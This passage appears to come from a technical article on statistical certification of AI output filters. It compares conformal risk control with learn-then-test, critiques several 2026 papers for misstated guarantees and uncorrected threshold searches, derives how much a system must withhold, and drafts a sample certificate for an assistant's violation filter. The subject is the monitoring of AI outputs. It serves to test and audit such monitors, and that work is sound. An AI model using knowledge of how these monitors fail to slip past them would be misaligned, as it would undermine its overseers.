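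A count of a method's failures should also come with the number of times it returned a result. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) compares ways to decide which intensive-care alarms to suppress. At a 2% target, split conformal prediction returned a policy in all 15 runs, and eight met the target. Learn-then-test with a Bonferroni correction returned no policy in any run, so it had no failures. According to the paper, the risk figures for split conformal prediction are not comparable with the others because that method controls a marginal quantity.

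### Splitting one dataset many times

Random splits of one dataset overlap, so 500 splits are not 500 independent trials. Salem and colleagues repeatedly split the same 1,172 science questions in half, so two of their calibration sets share about 293 questions on average. More splits give a more precise average for those questions, but no more information about new ones. If a pool of 2,000 outputs happens to contain 15 released violations at some setting when 20 would be typical, every split is drawn from a pool with unusually few violations at that setting.

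Salem and colleagues point out that zero failures in 500 splits is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. That limit applies only to further splits of the same questions, and the failure rate on new questions could be higher.

Random splits make the calibration and test examples exchangeable, whatever the data. If the loss meets the method's conditions, a correct implementation of conformal risk control will therefore meet its target on average over all splits of any dataset. Averaging the test loss over many random splits is a good way to find bugs, but it cannot show that future traffic will resemble the dataset.

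Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, distinguish the noise caused by repeated draws from the uncertainty caused by having a limited set of items. They tested models that choose from a list of options, using a threshold meant to guarantee a minimum accuracy on the cases the model decides alone. When calibration and test data came from the same source, accuracy fell below that minimum in 147 of 190 evaluations with thresholds based on observed accuracy, and in none with learn-then-test. On two sets of about 3,000 new items, the methods with a statistical margin, including learn-then-test, met the minimum in only four of six cases.

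Zhou and Wang ran a similar comparison with δ = 10%. In simulations with a 5% target, choosing thresholds by the observed error rate led to error rates above the target in 49% to 73% of trials. They then simulated data from six groups. When all the groups were mixed at random, the exact binomial and betting bounds failed in at most 1% of trials. When calibration used three groups and testing used the other three, the same bounds failed in 9% to 30% of trials.

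On real data, with a detector of AI-generated images, such failures came from the mix of image generators in the test set. At a 20% target, the exact bound never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three. A customer should therefore ask for a test split that resembles deployment, such as one with unseen generators, as well as the random split. Zhou and Wang recommend that papers report the bound, δ, how the data were split, and failure rates with confidence intervals. If all the splits come from one dataset, those intervals apply only to that dataset.

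### Guarantees credited to the wrong method

Some papers from 2026 credit conformal risk control with a guarantee it does not have.

| Source | How the guarantee holds | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues | In expectation | Average loss over all examples, for a monotone loss |
| *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (June 2026) | "With high probability" | Average loss among answered cases |
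| Salem and colleagues (July 2026) | With probability at least 1 − δ | Error rate among answered cases |

Both later descriptions wrongly present an average guarantee as a high-probability one, and the loss over all examples as the selective error rate. Zhou and Wang's introduction makes the same mistake. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that learn-then-test does provide the claimed guarantee if the examples are independent.

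The mistake in the June paper is mainly the name it gives its method. The algorithm is learn-then-test with a fixed sequence, so the guarantee can stay, but the name should change.

Salem and colleagues search 100 thresholds without correcting for it, so renaming the method would not repair the July paper's guarantee. They would need to stop at the first threshold that fails or divide δ by 100. They measured a failure rate of up to 11%, against a δ of 5%, but we can't tell from this how much of the excess the search caused. The calibration and test halves are the same size, so test noise alone could make a true failure rate of 5% appear to be near 10%.

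### When no useful threshold can pass

The June paper also works out how much a system has to withhold. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything and M the largest possible loss. To keep the average loss among answered cases at or below α, when μ is above α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (M − α)

If the system answers a share p of cases, those cases contribute at most αp to the overall average, and the rest contribute at most M(1 − p). So μ is at most αp + M(1 − p), and rearranging gives the limit. If 5% of the assistant's outputs break the rules, a 1% selective error rate requires withholding at least 4% of outputs. The limit applies even to a system that knows every label.

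Real systems have to withhold more because their scores rank cases imperfectly. Partial losses also raise the minimum. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 25%, the formula gives a minimum of one third, but a system that ranks cases perfectly has to withhold half. If the scores are unrelated to errors, the selective error rate is the same at every threshold, and the system has to withhold everything.

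The paper's experiments cover six language models, eight datasets and six confidence scores, with targets from 5% to 20% and δ = 10%. Of 716 combinations, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, empirical Bernstein 72 and a betting bound 80. The order changes with the target. At 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein came last because its extra term outweighs its gain from using the variance. On Natural Questions, the models were wrong about 80% of the time, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 78% of answers. No combination was certified on that dataset, even at a 20% target.

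The acceptance rate shows when a certified model meets its error target by withholding nearly all its answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one model met a 10% target with no test errors but withheld 99% of its answers, although the formula requires withholding only 39%. The test set had about 400 questions, so the error-free result is based on about four answers. At a 20% target, the model answered about half the questions.

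These TriviaQA figures come from an appendix table. For another model, Ministral-8B, the same table lists test error rates above the target in 22 of 32 cases, yet the main text cites it and reports no failures among certified settings. According to the caption, the table's values come from an "original run", and according to another appendix, an earlier version of the procedure did not stop at the first failed threshold. The 22 cases probably come from that version.

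Another comparison is skewed in favor of the certified thresholds. They withheld 7.5% of answers, while the uncertified ones withheld about 85%, but the 7.5% is an average over only the combinations that passed, nearly all of them on an easy data-extraction task.

The paper's second impossibility result concerns data that can change arbitrarily. If a method sees labels only for the cases it answers, an adversary can make its first answer wrong, which puts its observed error rate at 100%. Getting labels for withheld cases too, which the paper concludes is the remedy, does not stop this adversary, because the method still has to decide on each case before it sees the label. The paper's own monitor avoids the problem by limiting the average expected loss instead of the observed error rate.

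That monitor never exceeded the 10% target in 16 tests where the data changed, while fixed and adaptive thresholds both failed in 14. The paper cites acceptance rates of 65% to 97% as evidence that the monitor is useful, but those come from easier tests. In the 16 tests, any system that met the target would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of its answers.

### A certificate for the assistant

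Suppose the company uses learn-then-test on its 999 outputs, of which 50 are violations, and the loosest threshold that passes releases four of the violations. A complete certificate could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | λ = 0.69, so the system releases outputs that score below 0.31 |
| Claim | Released violations make up at most 1% of all outputs |
| Guarantee | High-probability over the calibration draw, with δ = 5% |
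| Loss | 1 if the system releases an output that reviewers would label a violation under the March policy, and 0 otherwise |
| Unit and population | Single outputs from the March version of the assistant, in ordinary traffic |
| Evidence | 999 independent random outputs, four released violations, exact binomial p-value of 2.9% |
| Fixed in advance | The detector, policy, sample size, α and δ, and 100 thresholds in order from strictest to loosest, with testing to stop at the first failure |
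| Attempts | One system, tested once |
| How often it acts | Releases 860 of 999 outputs (86%) and withholds 93 of 949 acceptable ones (9.8%) |
| Fallback | Release nothing |
| Assumptions | Future outputs come from the same distribution, and reviewers would label them in the same way |
| Expires | When the company changes the assistant, detector or policy, or when monitoring detects a higher risk |

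This certificate does not license the sentence "The answer on your screen has at most a 1% chance of breaking the rules."
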